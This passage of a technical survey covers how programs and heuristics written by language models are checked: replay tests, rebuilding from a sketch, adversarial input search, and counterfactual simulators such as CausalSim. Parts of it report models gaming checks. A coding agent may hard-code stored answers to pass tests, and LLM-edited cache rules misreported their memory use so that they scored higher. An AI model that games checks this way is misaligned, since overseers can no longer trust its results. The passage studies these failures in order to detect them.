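| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with replay scored highest every time, though its lead over simplification alone was under two points in two rows. That version also received ready-made templates and diagnostic tools, which may account for some of the gain. Simplification helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest, where Rodionov suggests that the agent was reorganising a program it did not yet understand. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the notes-only version cleared every public level, so a replay check was useful but not necessary for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol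 was released after the games, so its training data may include them.

Rodionov's agent could also override the program's drawing of the screen when it couldn't explain a visual detail. The verifier reported each override as a warning, which makes stored answers countable but doesn't prevent them.

### Two checks on a repair

A prediction about a game can be checked against the next screen, but in many businesses the correct output is whatever an expert would approve, and some of the expert's rules may be unwritten. Castle and Rubeck developed their method for this situation in a company's production system and demonstrate it on CatSynth, an invented program that recommends cat breeds.

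The method starts from a sketch, a short document that states the known rules and marks the open questions. When a case exposes a missing rule, an authorised person approves the correct output and the general rule behind it. A coding agent then revises the sketch and the program together. The agent sees only one failure at a time, so it has fewer answers to copy.

Two automatic checks follow. The replay applies the program's output to the recorded situation and tests whether the original problem is gone. The other check compares selected fields of the output, such as the action type and the cited rule, with the output the expert approved.

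In CatSynth's main example, an owner with an allergy wants a large, fluffy and affectionate cat. The program recommends a Persian, which the replay accepts because it meets all three wishes. The comparison rejects it because the approved answer is a Siberian, the breed that also satisfies the allergy rule in this invented data. In Castle and Rubeck's second example, a program corrects a total of hours by adding an entry when policy requires it to amend the existing one. The total is right, but the comparison catches the wrong operation. If the program instead amended the correct entry but put in the wrong number of hours, a comparison that checks only the operation would pass it, and the replay would reject it.

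A program with the line "for this owner, recommend a Siberian" passes both checks. Castle and Rubeck therefore add a review in which a person or a language model compares each output with the sketch, but a stored answer that happens to be correct would pass this review too.

### Discarding the program and rebuilding it

The regeneration test is meant to catch stored answers. From time to time, the team deletes the program and has the coding agent write a new one from the sketch and the existing code conventions, without the archive of past cases. The new program has to pass the whole regression set, which is the approved cases the team selected for repeated testing. Answers stored only in the old code are now gone, so if the new program fails a case, the sketch probably never contained the general rule.

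The test has two weak points. An agent could copy individual cases into the sketch, so a person has to check that each revision states a general rule. Also, when the rebuilt program fails, the agent sees the failed cases one by one until all of them pass, so it could store those answers again. The number of cases that pass on the first attempt would be a cleaner measure.

In the CatSynth experiment, GPT-5.4-mini worked through 14 prepared cases. It failed eight, which became approved counterexamples. Castle and Rubeck then used 21 withheld cases to compare three ways of producing the final program.

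| How the agent produced the program | Approved cases passed, of 8 | Withheld cases passed, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the original sketch and all the raw cases | 8 | 14 |
| Rebuilt from the revised sketch | 8 | 17 |
| Repaired step by step, keeping the old code | 8 | 16 |

The regression set could not distinguish the three programs. On the withheld cases, the program rebuilt from the revised sketch did best, but it beat the one built from the raw examples by only three cases and the repaired code by only one. Each method was run only once, so those gaps could be due to chance.

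A program can also fail a withheld case without having stored answers. In an earlier run, the repaired program failed three withheld cases, two of which needed a rule about noisy cats that no approved case had introduced. When the model received a complete specification at the start, its program passed all 21. Much of the apparent overfitting here may be due to missing information, which rebuilding the program can't supply.

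### How short a program has to be

Simplification and regeneration both rely on description length, the number of bits needed to write a rule down. A short rule is unlikely to fit many cases by luck, and a simple bound quantifies how unlikely.

Let a rule's error be the share of new cases it gets wrong. A rule with error above e fits m independent cases with probability at most (1 − e)^m, which is no more than exp(−em). There are 2^L programs of L bits, so the chance that any of the bad ones fits all m cases is at most 2^L · exp(−em). Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for e gives the result: with probability at least 1 − d, every program of L bits that fits all m cases has error at most

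(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

For L = 40 and d = 0.05, the bound is about 0.03 at m = 1,000. At m = 20 it is about 1.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) notes that the same logarithmic dependence on the number of possible programs is a classical result of learning theory.

The bound covers all programs of that length, so it holds even if the synthesiser was given every case and tried millions of candidates. It is no use for a lookup table, because the table grows with the record. If each stored answer takes b bits, L is at least bm, and the bound can't fall below b ln 2 however large m becomes. When b is 1.5, that minimum is more than 1. The invented guard that lists case numbers needs about seven bits for each number from 1 to 100, which keeps its bound above 4.8.

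The bound holds only if the recorded cases are independent draws from the same source as future ones. Counterexamples do not meet this condition, because the loop picks cases that defeated an earlier program. Successive moves in a game do not meet it either. The encoding that determines L must also be fixed before anyone sees the cases. If all the draws are failures, the bound does not cover false blocks.

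Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text. A completed MetaAct form might be nearly that short, but MetaAct has a median of two recorded failures, so the bound would be about 15. OPINE-World's programs averaged 1,004 lines in the test on unseen moves. Even at ten bits a line, which is far too few for real code, the bound would stay above 1 until the record contained about 7,000 independent moves. The longest win that Courtis and colleagues single out took 1,479 moves.

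If a fixed language model always regenerated the same program from the same sketch, without being given any failed cases, L could be the length of the sketch instead of the longer code. A 100-word sketch at ten bits a word would still need about 700 cases before the bound fell below 1, far more than the eight CatSynth had.

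## Robusta and direct planning heuristics: searching for inputs that break a rule

A program that predicts a game is either right or wrong about each recorded move. Many other rules, such as those that decide which files a cache should drop or which route network traffic should take, have no single right answer and only do better or worse on each input. Replaying such a rule produces a score, usually an average over recorded or random cases, which can look good even when the rule does very badly on a few inputs. Robusta, a system for designing network heuristics, uses an optimisation solver to look for those inputs. A related method for planning problems looks for states in which a heuristic leaves the planner stuck.

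### Good averages and rare failures

First fit is a simple rule for packing items into equal bins. It puts each item into the first bin that has room. Suppose items filling 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin arrive in that order. First fit uses three bins, but two are enough if the 49% item shares a bin with a 51% item. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) gives this example, which a search program found. Random tests can easily miss such a narrow weakness. If the two large items each filled 52% of a bin instead, even the best packing would need three bins, and first fit would look perfect.

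Suppose a rule fails on one input in 1,000. A test on 1,000 random inputs has about a 37% chance of missing the failure. If the test includes one such input and the rule does 40% worse there, the average falls by only 0.04 percentage points, which a tiny gain on the other 999 inputs would offset.

Recorded workloads are the usual basis for scoring. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027), in *VULCAN*, a paper first released in December 2025 ahead of a 2027 conference, had language models write cache rules. Each rule scores the stored objects, and the cache drops the object with the lowest score. The search plays back the first million requests of a recorded trace, keeps the rules that perform best, and finally runs the winner on the full trace. Across 32 combinations of trace, cache size and object size, the winner beat all nine established rules in two cases and ranked in the top three in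 13. The later requests are new to the rule but come from the same source as the first million. (Playback also assumes that the rule would not have changed the requests, which is a separate problem.)

The same paper shows that a good average can hide many poor results. It tests schedulers for cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. One established, human-designed scheduler saves money on average compared with a simple greedy rule but costs more in 52% of the 21,600 test cases.

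A bug can also raise a rule's score. When Dwivedula and colleagues let a language model edit the cache program freely, several of the resulting rules, including the best-scoring one, reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per object but used up to 40. The cache therefore held more objects than its limit allowed, which raised the hit rate. Another rule contained a memory error that no test triggered. Vulcan prevents such faults by having the model write only the scoring function, in a restricted language that has no commands for managing memory.

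### What a heuristic analyser computes

A heuristic analyser searches for the input on which a rule does worst compared with a better method. The analyser that Robusta uses, MetaOpt, comes from Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*. The user describes the heuristic H and a reference H′, which is often the best possible solution. MetaOpt then looks for the input I that maximises the gap

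H′(I) − H(I),

where H(I) and H′(I) measure how well each method does on I. Instead of trying inputs one at a time, it translates both methods into equations and inequalities and passes them to a solver.

One of its subjects was demand pinning, a heuristic Microsoft used to route traffic between its data centres. Demand pinning sends every small demand along its shortest path, then calculates the best routes for the large ones using the remaining capacity. This is fast because the slow calculation covers only the large demands.

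Namyar and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a five-node network. The links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 can each carry 100 units. A longer route from 1 to 3, through 4 and 5, can carry 50. Demand pinning treats any demand of up to 50 units as small.

| Demand | Units requested | Carried by demand pinning | Carried by the best routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 50 | 50, through 2 | 50, through 4 and 5 |
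| 1 to 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The small demand takes the route with fewer links and uses up half the capacity that both large demands need. Demand pinning therefore carries 40% less traffic than the best routing. On a large real network layout, MetaOpt found demands for which the gap was 33.9% of the network's total capacity.

MetaOpt returns an input and the size of the gap but doesn't explain the gap. Namyar and colleagues studied the inputs and noticed that demand pinning did badly when small demands had to travel far. They changed the heuristic to pin a demand only if its shortest path had few links, which made the worst gap 12.5 times smaller.

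### Robusta: a separate strategy for each region

Robusta automates that last step by giving the analyser's findings to a language model. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues tested it on demand pinning in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025).

A single bad input is a poor guide to what needs fixing, so Robusta uses XPlain, the tool from the 2024 paper, to find whole regions of bad inputs.

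1. MetaOpt finds one bad input.
2. XPlain samples inputs around it and extends the sampled area in the directions where many of the samples are also bad.
3. A regression tree, which splits the samples by a series of thresholds, draws a tighter boundary.
4. A statistical test confirms that the gaps are larger inside the boundary than just outside it.
5. MetaOpt searches again with that region excluded, until it finds no more bad inputs.

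XPlain then runs the heuristic and the reference on samples from each region and records where their choices differ. In the five-node network, the explanation would be that demand pinning sends traffic from node 1 to node 3 through node 2, while the best routing sends it through nodes 4 and 5.

The language model first compares bad and ordinary inputs from the region and describes the pattern. It then suggests improvements in words, based on that description, the explanation and the heuristic's code. Finally, it writes new code using the suggestions and some of the worst inputs. The search keeps the code if it reduces the largest gap on a batch of training inputs from the region. In a separate test of a single search step, suggestions in words worked better than giving the model the raw inputs and explanations, which made the prompt much longer.

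In one region, a few large demands shared crowded links with many small ones. The new heuristic for that region reverses the order of demand pinning by placing the largest demands first. In the five-node network, this order fills the two direct links with the large demands and sends the small one through nodes 4 and 5, so the network carries all 250 units.

The same change can make the routing worse for other demands. In an invented variation, suppose the demand from 1 to 3 is 100 units and the other two are 90 each. A rule that only placed the largest demand first would send all 100 units through 2, fill both links, and carry nothing else. Demand pinning would have no small demands to pin, so it would find the best routing, which carries 240. Robusta reduces this risk by using each new heuristic only in the region the model wrote it for. The code for this region also recalculates the routes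 around the three busiest links, which should correct some of these mistakes.

Karimi and colleagues compared Robusta with FunSearch, an earlier method that uses a language model to mutate and recombine programs and keeps those that score well on random samples. They used a network with 20 nodes and 30 links, ran each experiment 20 times with the model o4-mini, and tested the results on 1,500 held-out inputs. The table gives each gap as a percentage of the original heuristic's gap.

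| Method | Largest gap | Average gap | Running time relative to demand pinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 14% | 2.07% | 0.96 |
| Robusta | 0.5% | 0.01% | 1.00 |

Robusta's largest gap was 28 times smaller, at almost the same running time. But the 0.5% figure covers only those 1,500 inputs, and other inputs could produce a larger gap. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of each heuristic, and the language models could not write one for their own code. Karimi and colleagues therefore searched only for inputs on which demand pinning performs badly, and used those same inputs to test every later heuristic. A new heuristic could have a weakness that these inputs would not reveal.

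The average gap may not describe ordinary traffic either. In the paper's other experiments, the held-out inputs were ones on which demand pinning does badly, and the same is probably true here. The improvement also shrank on a larger network, where a heuristic designed on a smaller network reduced demand pinning's worst gap from 46% to 27%.

### The direct property in planning

For some problems, a heuristic can be checked without a reference solution. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal, and the planner has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A planning heuristic estimates each state's distance from the goal. The simplest way to use it is hill climbing, which always takes an action that lowers this estimate and gets stuck if no action does.

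Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, had a language model write heuristics on which hill climbing never gets stuck, which they call direct. A heuristic is direct if it meets two conditions in every non-goal state that can be reached from the starting state by actions that each lower the heuristic value. At least one action must lower the value further, and no action that lowers it may lead to a state from which the goal is unreachable. Because the value falls at every step, hill climbing can't visit a state twice, so with finitely many states it must reach the goal.

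To check the property, a program explores all of these paths on each training task. When it finds a state where no action lowers the number, it stops and gives the language model a counterexample containing the state, its number, and every possible next state with its number. The model also receives its earlier attempts and how they failed.

In one example from Blocksworld, where an arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, block 1 sits on block 2 and block 3 sits on block 4. The task is to swap the two upper blocks. An early heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, so the starting state scored 4. Lifting block 3 raised the score to 5, because the heuristic subtracted one for the block already picked up but added a penalty of two for block 1 still covering the destination. Lifting block 1 also gave 5, so both useful moves appeared to lead away from the goal.

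The counterexample shows the language model that the score can only rise from 4 to 5. The final heuristic detects that the two blocks obstruct each other before the arm has lifted either one, so it applies the penalty from the start. The starting state now scores 6, and lifting either block lowers the score to 5.

A count of solved tasks could easily miss this fault. Planners commonly use greedy best-first search, which keeps a list of alternative states to return to when its current path stops making progress. It can therefore complete the swap despite the misleading numbers, and the task counts as solved. Even when hill climbing solves a task, it tests only one path, but the property must hold on every path where the number keeps falling.

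In one Blocksworld run, the first four candidates failed at the 6th, 17th, 18th and 74th of 99 training tasks. Over three runs on each of ten planning domains, the model needed a total of 101 candidates to pass all the training checks, an average of 3.4 per run. The domains included delivery trucks, lifts, satellites and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which was the hardest and needed nine candidates per run. An earlier method generated 25 candidates for each domain and kept the one that solved the most training tasks.

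The test set had 900 unseen tasks, most of them much larger than the training tasks.

| Heuristic | Solved with greedy best-first search | Solved with hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF, a standard heuristic designed by people | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 candidates | 573 | 430 |
| Repaired using solved-task counts | 572.7 | 412.3 |
| Repaired using the direct property | Not reported | 623.3 |

The last two rows are the closest comparison because both use the same repair loop and average three runs. Heuristics repaired with solved-task counts worked about as well as the earlier method when the search could backtrack, but solved far fewer tasks with hill climbing. The version with counts also received no failing state, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a stricter check from that of more informative feedback. The direct heuristics were not the best in every domain. In Blocksworld,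 they solved 77.3 of 90 tasks on average, while the best of 25 candidates solved all 90 with hill climbing.

Hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 test runs, which is good evidence that the heuristics generalise but doesn't prove that they are direct on the unseen tasks. About 830 runs reached the time limit and might have got stuck later, and each successful run followed only one path. The training check was also incomplete, because Pereira and colleagues stopped it after 30 seconds per task and counted the task as passed if no violation had appeared by then.

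### Using the old program as the reference

Analysers such as MetaOpt can take minutes to hours even on small problems. For many programs, nobody has written the mathematical model these analysers need, or the best solution takes too much computation to find. In those cases, the program that the new rule would replace can serve as the reference.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, did this for 30 programs that language models had developed from human-written versions. Their system runs the old and new programs on the same input and searches for inputs on which the new one crashes, runs much slower, uses much more memory or gives a worse solution. To avoid finding the same fault repeatedly, it favours inputs that make the new program execute its lines in new proportions. It found 49 distinct weaknesses, 25 in speed, 11 in memory use, seven in correctness and six in solution quality.

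One program decides which graphics processor should host each of several language models. The original version puts each model on the least loaded processor. An evolved version scored higher on the benchmark, partly by placing large, busy models first. When many small models were busy, the evolved version placed them too late and did worse than the original.

Testing with random inputs, small mutations of promising inputs and a simple language-model agent found none of the six losses in quality within six hours, because those losses depended on particular combinations of settings. Any score below the original's counted as a loss, so the count doesn't show how serious the losses were. When Zhou and colleagues added the search to the development loop and penalised programs with weaknesses, the final programs avoided those weaknesses, but their benchmark gains over the original program also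 shrank, in some cases almost to zero.

Another shortcut is to look for the worst inputs on small problems, where the best solution is quick to compute. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules improved in this way also work on large problems. In one packing task, these rules did worse than first fit on 11% of large workloads, compared with 0.08% for rules that a language model had developed using large workloads from the start. On a traffic-routing task, the two approaches performed about equally.

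### How much a rare case should count

The worst input may never occur in use, and a rule designed around it could perform worse on ordinary inputs without any benefit. Namyar and colleagues partly answer this objection for demand pinning. When they restricted MetaOpt to demands with a pattern typical of real traffic, in which only a few pairs of nodes communicate, the worst gap fell by less than 1%. Bad inputs therefore exist even among demands with this pattern, though the result doesn't show how often they occur.

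*RAISE* (2026) keeps its search for hard inputs close to the training cases. Across 95 test datasets, it had the best average result among the learned methods when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. How much weight the hard inputs should have is a separate question.

Karimi and colleagues (2026) study that question with requests for space on a graphics processor. Requests arrive one at a time, and a rule must accept or reject each without knowing how many more will come. The baseline accepts requests in order while there is room. They developed rules on two days of recorded requests and tested them on five later days.

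| How the search scored a rule | Average gain over the baseline | Streams on which the rule did worse than the baseline | Average change on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the baseline | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Same, with a search for hard streams | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| *RAISE* | 35.5% | 7.4% | 8.6% worse |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

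When the search scored rules by their average result, it favoured rules that rejected low-value requests and waited for better ones. These rules did well on long streams but could leave space unused on short ones. Adding hard streams didn't help, because the search still averaged the results, and large gains on other streams outweighed the losses.

The last row uses a score called conditional value at risk. For each of 1,000 streams, the search subtracts the baseline's cost from the new rule's cost, then averages the 50 worst differences. If that average is negative, the new rule has a lower average cost than the baseline on those 50 streams, and therefore on all 1,000. The resulting rules limited how long they waited and almost never did worse than the baseline, but they lost more than half of the average gain.

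The researchers also used the score to certify finished rules on fresh workloads. To estimate, with 99% confidence, the share of differences below any given value to within one percentage point, they needed at least

ln(100) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 23,026

independent workloads. They used about 28,000 per problem, far more than most records of failures contain. Of 35 rules for seven problems, 24 earned a certificate, but none of the five for the packing task did. A certificate covers only the mix of workloads on which the researchers tested the rule, and it lapses if that mix changes.

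Some problems allow a simpler safeguard. If the whole input is known in advance, a program can run both the old rule and the new one and keep the better result. This takes more computing time, but the result is never worse than the old rule's. A cache or an admission rule can't do this because it has to act before the next request arrives and can't undo earlier decisions.

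## CausalSim: replaying a trace that the new rule would have changed

Replaying a recorded trace against a new rule assumes that the new rule would have met the same conditions as the old one. This is often nearly true for a cache, because people request files without knowing which ones it holds. It is false for video streaming, because the logged download speed depends partly on what the old rule chose to download. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) describe a simulator, *CausalSim*, that drops this assumption, and they tested one of its predictions on real viewers.

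### How a quality choice changes the recorded speed

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk at several qualities. Higher quality means a larger file. The player keeps a buffer of downloaded video, and a rule uses the buffer level and recent download speeds to pick the quality of the next chunk. If the buffer runs out, the video stalls.

A connection starts slowly and speeds up toward the network's capacity, so a small file may finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed. In an invented example, every download loses one second to this slow start and then runs at 8 megabits per second.

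| Quality (invented example) | File size | Download time | Speed in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 megabits | 1.5 seconds | 2.7 megabits per second |
| High | 16 megabits | 3 seconds | 5.3 megabits per second |

Suppose the old rule always chose low quality. A replay applies the logged speed of 2.7 to a new, high-quality rule and predicts that each chunk will take 6 seconds. With 4 seconds of video in the buffer, the replay shows a two-second stall. On the real network, the chunk would arrive after 3 seconds without a stall, so the replay check would reject a good rule. If the old rule always chose high quality, the replay would instead underestimate the time for a low-quality chunk, predicting 0.75 seconds when the true time is 1.5.

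In the causal graph, one arrow runs to the download speed from the hidden condition of the network and another from the chosen quality. The speed, the quality and the current buffer level then determine the next buffer level, which influences the next choice. In symbols,

speed = F(quality, hidden condition)

next buffer level = G(buffer level, speed, quality).

Ordinary playback leaves out the arrow from quality to speed.

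Alomar and colleagues showed that this matters using data from Puffer, a public streaming site that assigns each viewing session to a rule at random. They used more than 230,000 sessions on slow connections, recorded under five rules between July 2020 and June 2021. Random assignment should give every rule the same mix of networks, yet the logged speeds differed between rules. When they replayed traces recorded under one rule (BOLA2) to simulate another (BBA), the predicted buffer levels looked more like BOLA2's than BBA's.

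### Estimating the hidden condition

The capacity of a network link doesn't depend on one viewer's choice of video quality, so a trace of capacities would be safe to replay. The log doesn't contain capacities, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate something similar.

In the simplest case, one rule always picks low quality, another always picks high, and a chunk's speed is the hidden condition multiplied by a factor that depends on the quality. Two large groups assigned to these rules at random have the same average hidden condition, so any difference in their average speeds must come from the factors. If the average is 3 megabits per second for low quality and 6 for high, the high-quality factor is twice the low-quality one. A low-quality chunk that arrived at 2 megabits per second would have arrived at 4 in high quality.

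Describing real connections takes more than one ratio. In the invented example, high quality doubles the speed on an 8-megabit link but multiplies it by only 1.6 on a 4-megabit link. Alomar and colleagues prove that recovery is still possible when r hidden factors combine to produce the speed. Among other conditions, the proof requires at least r measurements per step and, with A possible qualities, at least A × r sufficiently different rules. With six qualities and one factor, that means at least six rules. CausalSim itself uses neural networks, which are more flexible but lack this guarantee.

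1. The operator assigns sessions at random to several rules and logs each choice, speed and buffer level.
2. One model reads the quality and speed of a chunk and estimates the hidden condition.
3. A second model, the discriminator, tries to guess from this estimate which rule the session used. The true condition gives no clue, because the assignment was random, so training pushes the first model towards estimates that defeat the discriminator.
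4. A third model predicts the next buffer level from the estimate, the quality and the current buffer level. This forces the estimate to keep the information that matters.
5. To simulate a new rule, CausalSim starts from the beginning of a recorded session. At each chunk, the new rule chooses a quality, and the third model combines that choice with the estimated condition to predict the next buffer level. The new rule makes its next choice from there.

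The first model minimises

prediction error − κ × discriminator's error,

where κ sets the weight of the second term. Without that term, the model could simply pass on the logged speed as its estimate, and the simulation would repeat the mistake of ordinary playback. With it, such an estimate scores badly, because logged speeds help to reveal the rule.

CausalSim still assumes that the new rule cannot change the hidden condition itself. Alomar and colleagues therefore exclude rules that choose a route through the internet, since a different route has different links and competing traffic.

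### Tests on a withheld rule and on real viewers

The CausalSim paper tested the method on three Puffer rules. For each one, it withheld all of that rule's data, trained CausalSim on the other four rules, and predicted how often video would stall under the withheld rule. CausalSim's predictions were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary playback and 29% to 187% for a neural network trained on the logs without the discriminator. CausalSim's average error in the distribution of buffer levels was also 53% lower than ordinary playback's and 61% lower than the neural network's.

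CausalSim's gain was largest when the old and new rules made very different choices. When the rules made similar choices, all three methods did well, and in about 30% of all comparisons the plain neural network was slightly better than CausalSim. CausalSim also misranked two rules with similar stall rates. These tests compare whole groups of viewers, because nobody can observe how the same session would have gone under another rule. In a synthetic environment, where that outcome was known for each session, CausalSim's average error was about 5%, half that of the alternatives.

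The deployment was a harder test. A rule called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer, and Alomar and colleagues suspected that its settings were poor. They simulated more than 150 variants of the two rules in two days and deployed one new version of BOLA1. Ordinary playback predicted that this version would stall 34% more than BBA. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the new version. With real viewers, BBA stalled 43% more.

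A replay check based on ordinary playback would have rejected a rule that worked. But this was one variant, tested on a later population of viewers whose networks had changed, so the closeness of 58% and 43% is weak evidence of CausalSim's usual accuracy. The direction of the difference is better evidence, because the two simulators predicted opposite directions.

In some systems, playback makes no sense. For example, the logged time for a job on a slow server can't be reused for a fast one. In a synthetic test with eight servers of different speeds, where the hidden condition was the size of each job, CausalSim's median error for processing time was 24%, compared with 124% for a neural network without CausalSim's correction.

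### Why a log of failures is not enough

CausalSim needs data from several rules, with sessions randomly assigned among them. A log of agent failures usually comes from a single rule, whose actions depended on conditions that also affect the outcome. Even a log from a randomised trial becomes unsuitable if only the failures are kept. Suppose a cautious streaming rule stalls only on terrible connections, while a bold one also stalls on mediocre ones. The two sets of failures then contain different mixes of networks, even though random assignment gave both rules the same mix. CausalSim would force the hidden conditions in the two sets to match and wrongly attribute the difference to the rules' actions.

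An older method for recommendation rules shows more directly why random choice matters. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) wanted to predict how often visitors to Yahoo's front page would click on articles chosen by a new rule. A log shows whether a visitor clicked on the displayed article, but not whether they would have clicked on another.

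Their solution needs a log in which the site displayed a random article to each visitor. The estimator goes through the visits in order and checks which article the new rule would have displayed. If it matches the article in the log, the estimator keeps the visit and counts any click; otherwise it discards the visit. With K articles, each visit is kept with probability 1/K, regardless of who the visitor was or whether they clicked. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample of those the new rule would have met in use, and their click rate is an unbiased estimate of the rule's click rate, provided the visits are independent draws from the same source.

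This method needs a lot of data. Li and colleagues had about 40 million random visits and about 20 articles to choose from at any time, so a new rule would choose the same article as the log in only about two million visits. The estimated click rates were very close to those of a rule running on the live site over the same ten days.

Discarding visits also distorts time for a rule that learns as it goes. With 20 articles, the rule learns from only one visit in 20, so the news ages 20 times faster relative to its learning. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) argues that this can heavily bias the estimator, because articles stay active for only a few hours to two days and lose appeal throughout.

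The guarantee does not hold if the log contains only failures. Suppose the invented delivery agent chose between a north and a south depot by coin toss for 1,000 bookings. Each depot received 500 parcels and failed on 60, so a rule that always picks the south depot would not change the failure rate.

| Method (invented example) | Cases used | Result for "always pick south" |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' estimator on the full log | 500 south bookings, 60 of them failures | 12% failure rate, the same as before |
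| Replay on failures, counting each changed choice as a repair | 120 failures, 60 of them at the north depot | Failures fall by half |

A rule that always picks north would get the same false credit. The estimator can't correct this using the smaller log, because every case it kept would be a failure and every rule would get a failure rate of 100%. Its proof requires the chance of keeping a case to be independent of the outcome, but selecting failures makes that chance depend entirely on the outcome.

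Restoring the successes removes this fault, but the agent must still have chosen at random. If it had sent only urgent parcels to the south depot, that depot's record would cover only urgent parcels. Li and colleagues note that the method can be adapted to unequal probabilities, though this discards more data. No adjustment helps with an action that the old rule never took, such as a refusal by a guard that did not yet exist.

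The method also suits single decisions better than long episodes. A streaming session may involve 47 choices among six qualities. If the logged choices were random, only about one session in 4 × 10³⁶ would match a given new rule at every choice. CausalSim can use sessions that don't match because it models what would have happened after a different choice, but its accuracy depends on that model.

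### Replay checks for streaming rules in 2026

Language models now write and repair streaming rules, but checking those rules still depends on recorded traces. *SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop much like the one for the delivery agent. A language model reads sessions in which video over Starlink satellite links stalled badly, then proposes a patch to the streaming rule. The system accepts the patch if replay shows fewer severe stalls on the new traces and no unacceptable drop in performance on stored older ones. For one established rule, RobustMPC, the share of sessions with severe stalls fell from 2.60% to 0.40%.

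The replay runs each patched rule over the measured sequence of speeds, so it relies on the fixed-trace assumption. A patch that prevents stalls will often choose smaller files. If small files download at lower speeds on these links than the speeds in the log, as in the invented example, the patch will help less than it does in the replay.

*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the rules that choose among five existing streaming controllers. Each time a new type of network arrives, a rewrite must raise the average score across all networks by at least 0.01 and leave no network more than 0.01 below its previous best. The score rewards high quality and penalises stalls and abrupt changes. Of 40 rewrites, 12 passed and raised the average from 1.43 to 1.79, compared with 1.66 for the best single controller.

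Fixed traces make small differences between rules easier to detect. One rule's average score varied by 0.026 between random sets of episodes, enough to hide a gain of 0.01. He and Liu ran the old and new rules on identical episodes, so most of that variation cancelled out.

Their simulator treats each trace as the capacity of the link rather than the speed of a past download. They acknowledge that a real service would have to estimate this capacity from its logs, and suggest using CausalSim to do this. They also tested the final rules in a real video player, where they ranked in the same order as in the simulator. But the test slowed each download according to a recorded trace, so it checked the simulator's model of the player but not the fixed-trace assumption.

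On 5G networks, even the capacity can depend on the rule, because a base station gives more of its radio resources to phones with more data waiting. *CellTwin* (Wan, Xie and Jamieson, 2026) shows this on a commercial network. Standard recording tools flood the connection to find its maximum speed, so the base station gives them a larger share than an ordinary application would receive.

In one experiment, a video player shared the network with a large, aggressive download. The recording tool had competed evenly with that download and received about half the capacity. When Wan and colleagues replayed the recording, the player chose 4K video. On the live network, the player paused between chunks, the base station gave most of the capacity to the download, and the player settled on a much lower quality. Replay made the bolder choice look better than it was here, but worse than it was in the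 invented example, so no fixed correction would work for both.

Wan and colleagues replaced the recording with a model of the base station's decisions, trained using random mixtures of applications on one to four phones. The model reduced the error in the video player's chosen quality from 7% to below 1%, and the error in web page loading times by up to 55%. The results come from one operator's network, and other base stations may follow different rules.

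### AlphaEvolve's scheduling function

Google tested a synthesised rule on recorded workloads and then measured it in use, and the rule passed both times. It was one result of *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and automated tests select the best versions. The rule is a short function for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If Borg fills a machine's processors while much of its memory is free, no further job will fit and the free memory is stranded.

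For each machine with room for a job, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use and m the share of its free memory. The function gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the highest score. Suppose a job would use half of both resources on one machine, and half the processor capacity but an eighth of the memory on another. The scores are −3 and about −4.9, so the job goes to the first machine and leaves its resources in balance.

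The search scored candidate functions in a simulator that used historical snapshots of jobs and machines. Google then tested the winner on more recent workloads that the search had not used, and deployed it in all its data centres. Measurements there confirmed the simulated gain. According to Google DeepMind, the function had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

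This agreement is good evidence that the fixed-trace assumption did little harm in this case. A plausible reason is that people submit most jobs without regard to which machine will run them. The function ranks only machines that Borg has already found suitable, which limits the damage a bad ranking can do.

The agreement doesn't validate the simulator for other rules. A rule that packed jobs more tightly might slow them down by making them compete for the same machine, and Alomar and colleagues give such interference as an example of a hidden condition in job scheduling. The agreement also doesn't show how many good rules the simulator rejected, because Google measured only the winning rule in use. The announcement gives the measured gain but no numerical forecast of it, and describes no randomised comparison with the old function.

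A simulator can also match real results on average while missing the effects of the change. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether simulators of software services can predict the results of an intervention. A dummy simulator that replayed the service without the intervention matched 75.7% of all responses but scored 0% on the measure of the intervention's effects.

Running both rules on the same requests in a live system is a closer test, though it has similar gaps. *FIRE* (2026) describes a platform that sends recorded requests to the old and new versions of a service. The platform samples at most one request in about 14,800, so it does not reproduce whole user sessions or the full mix of simultaneous requests. The two versions may also share a supporting service. If the new version overloads it, the old version slows down too, and the comparison understates the harm.

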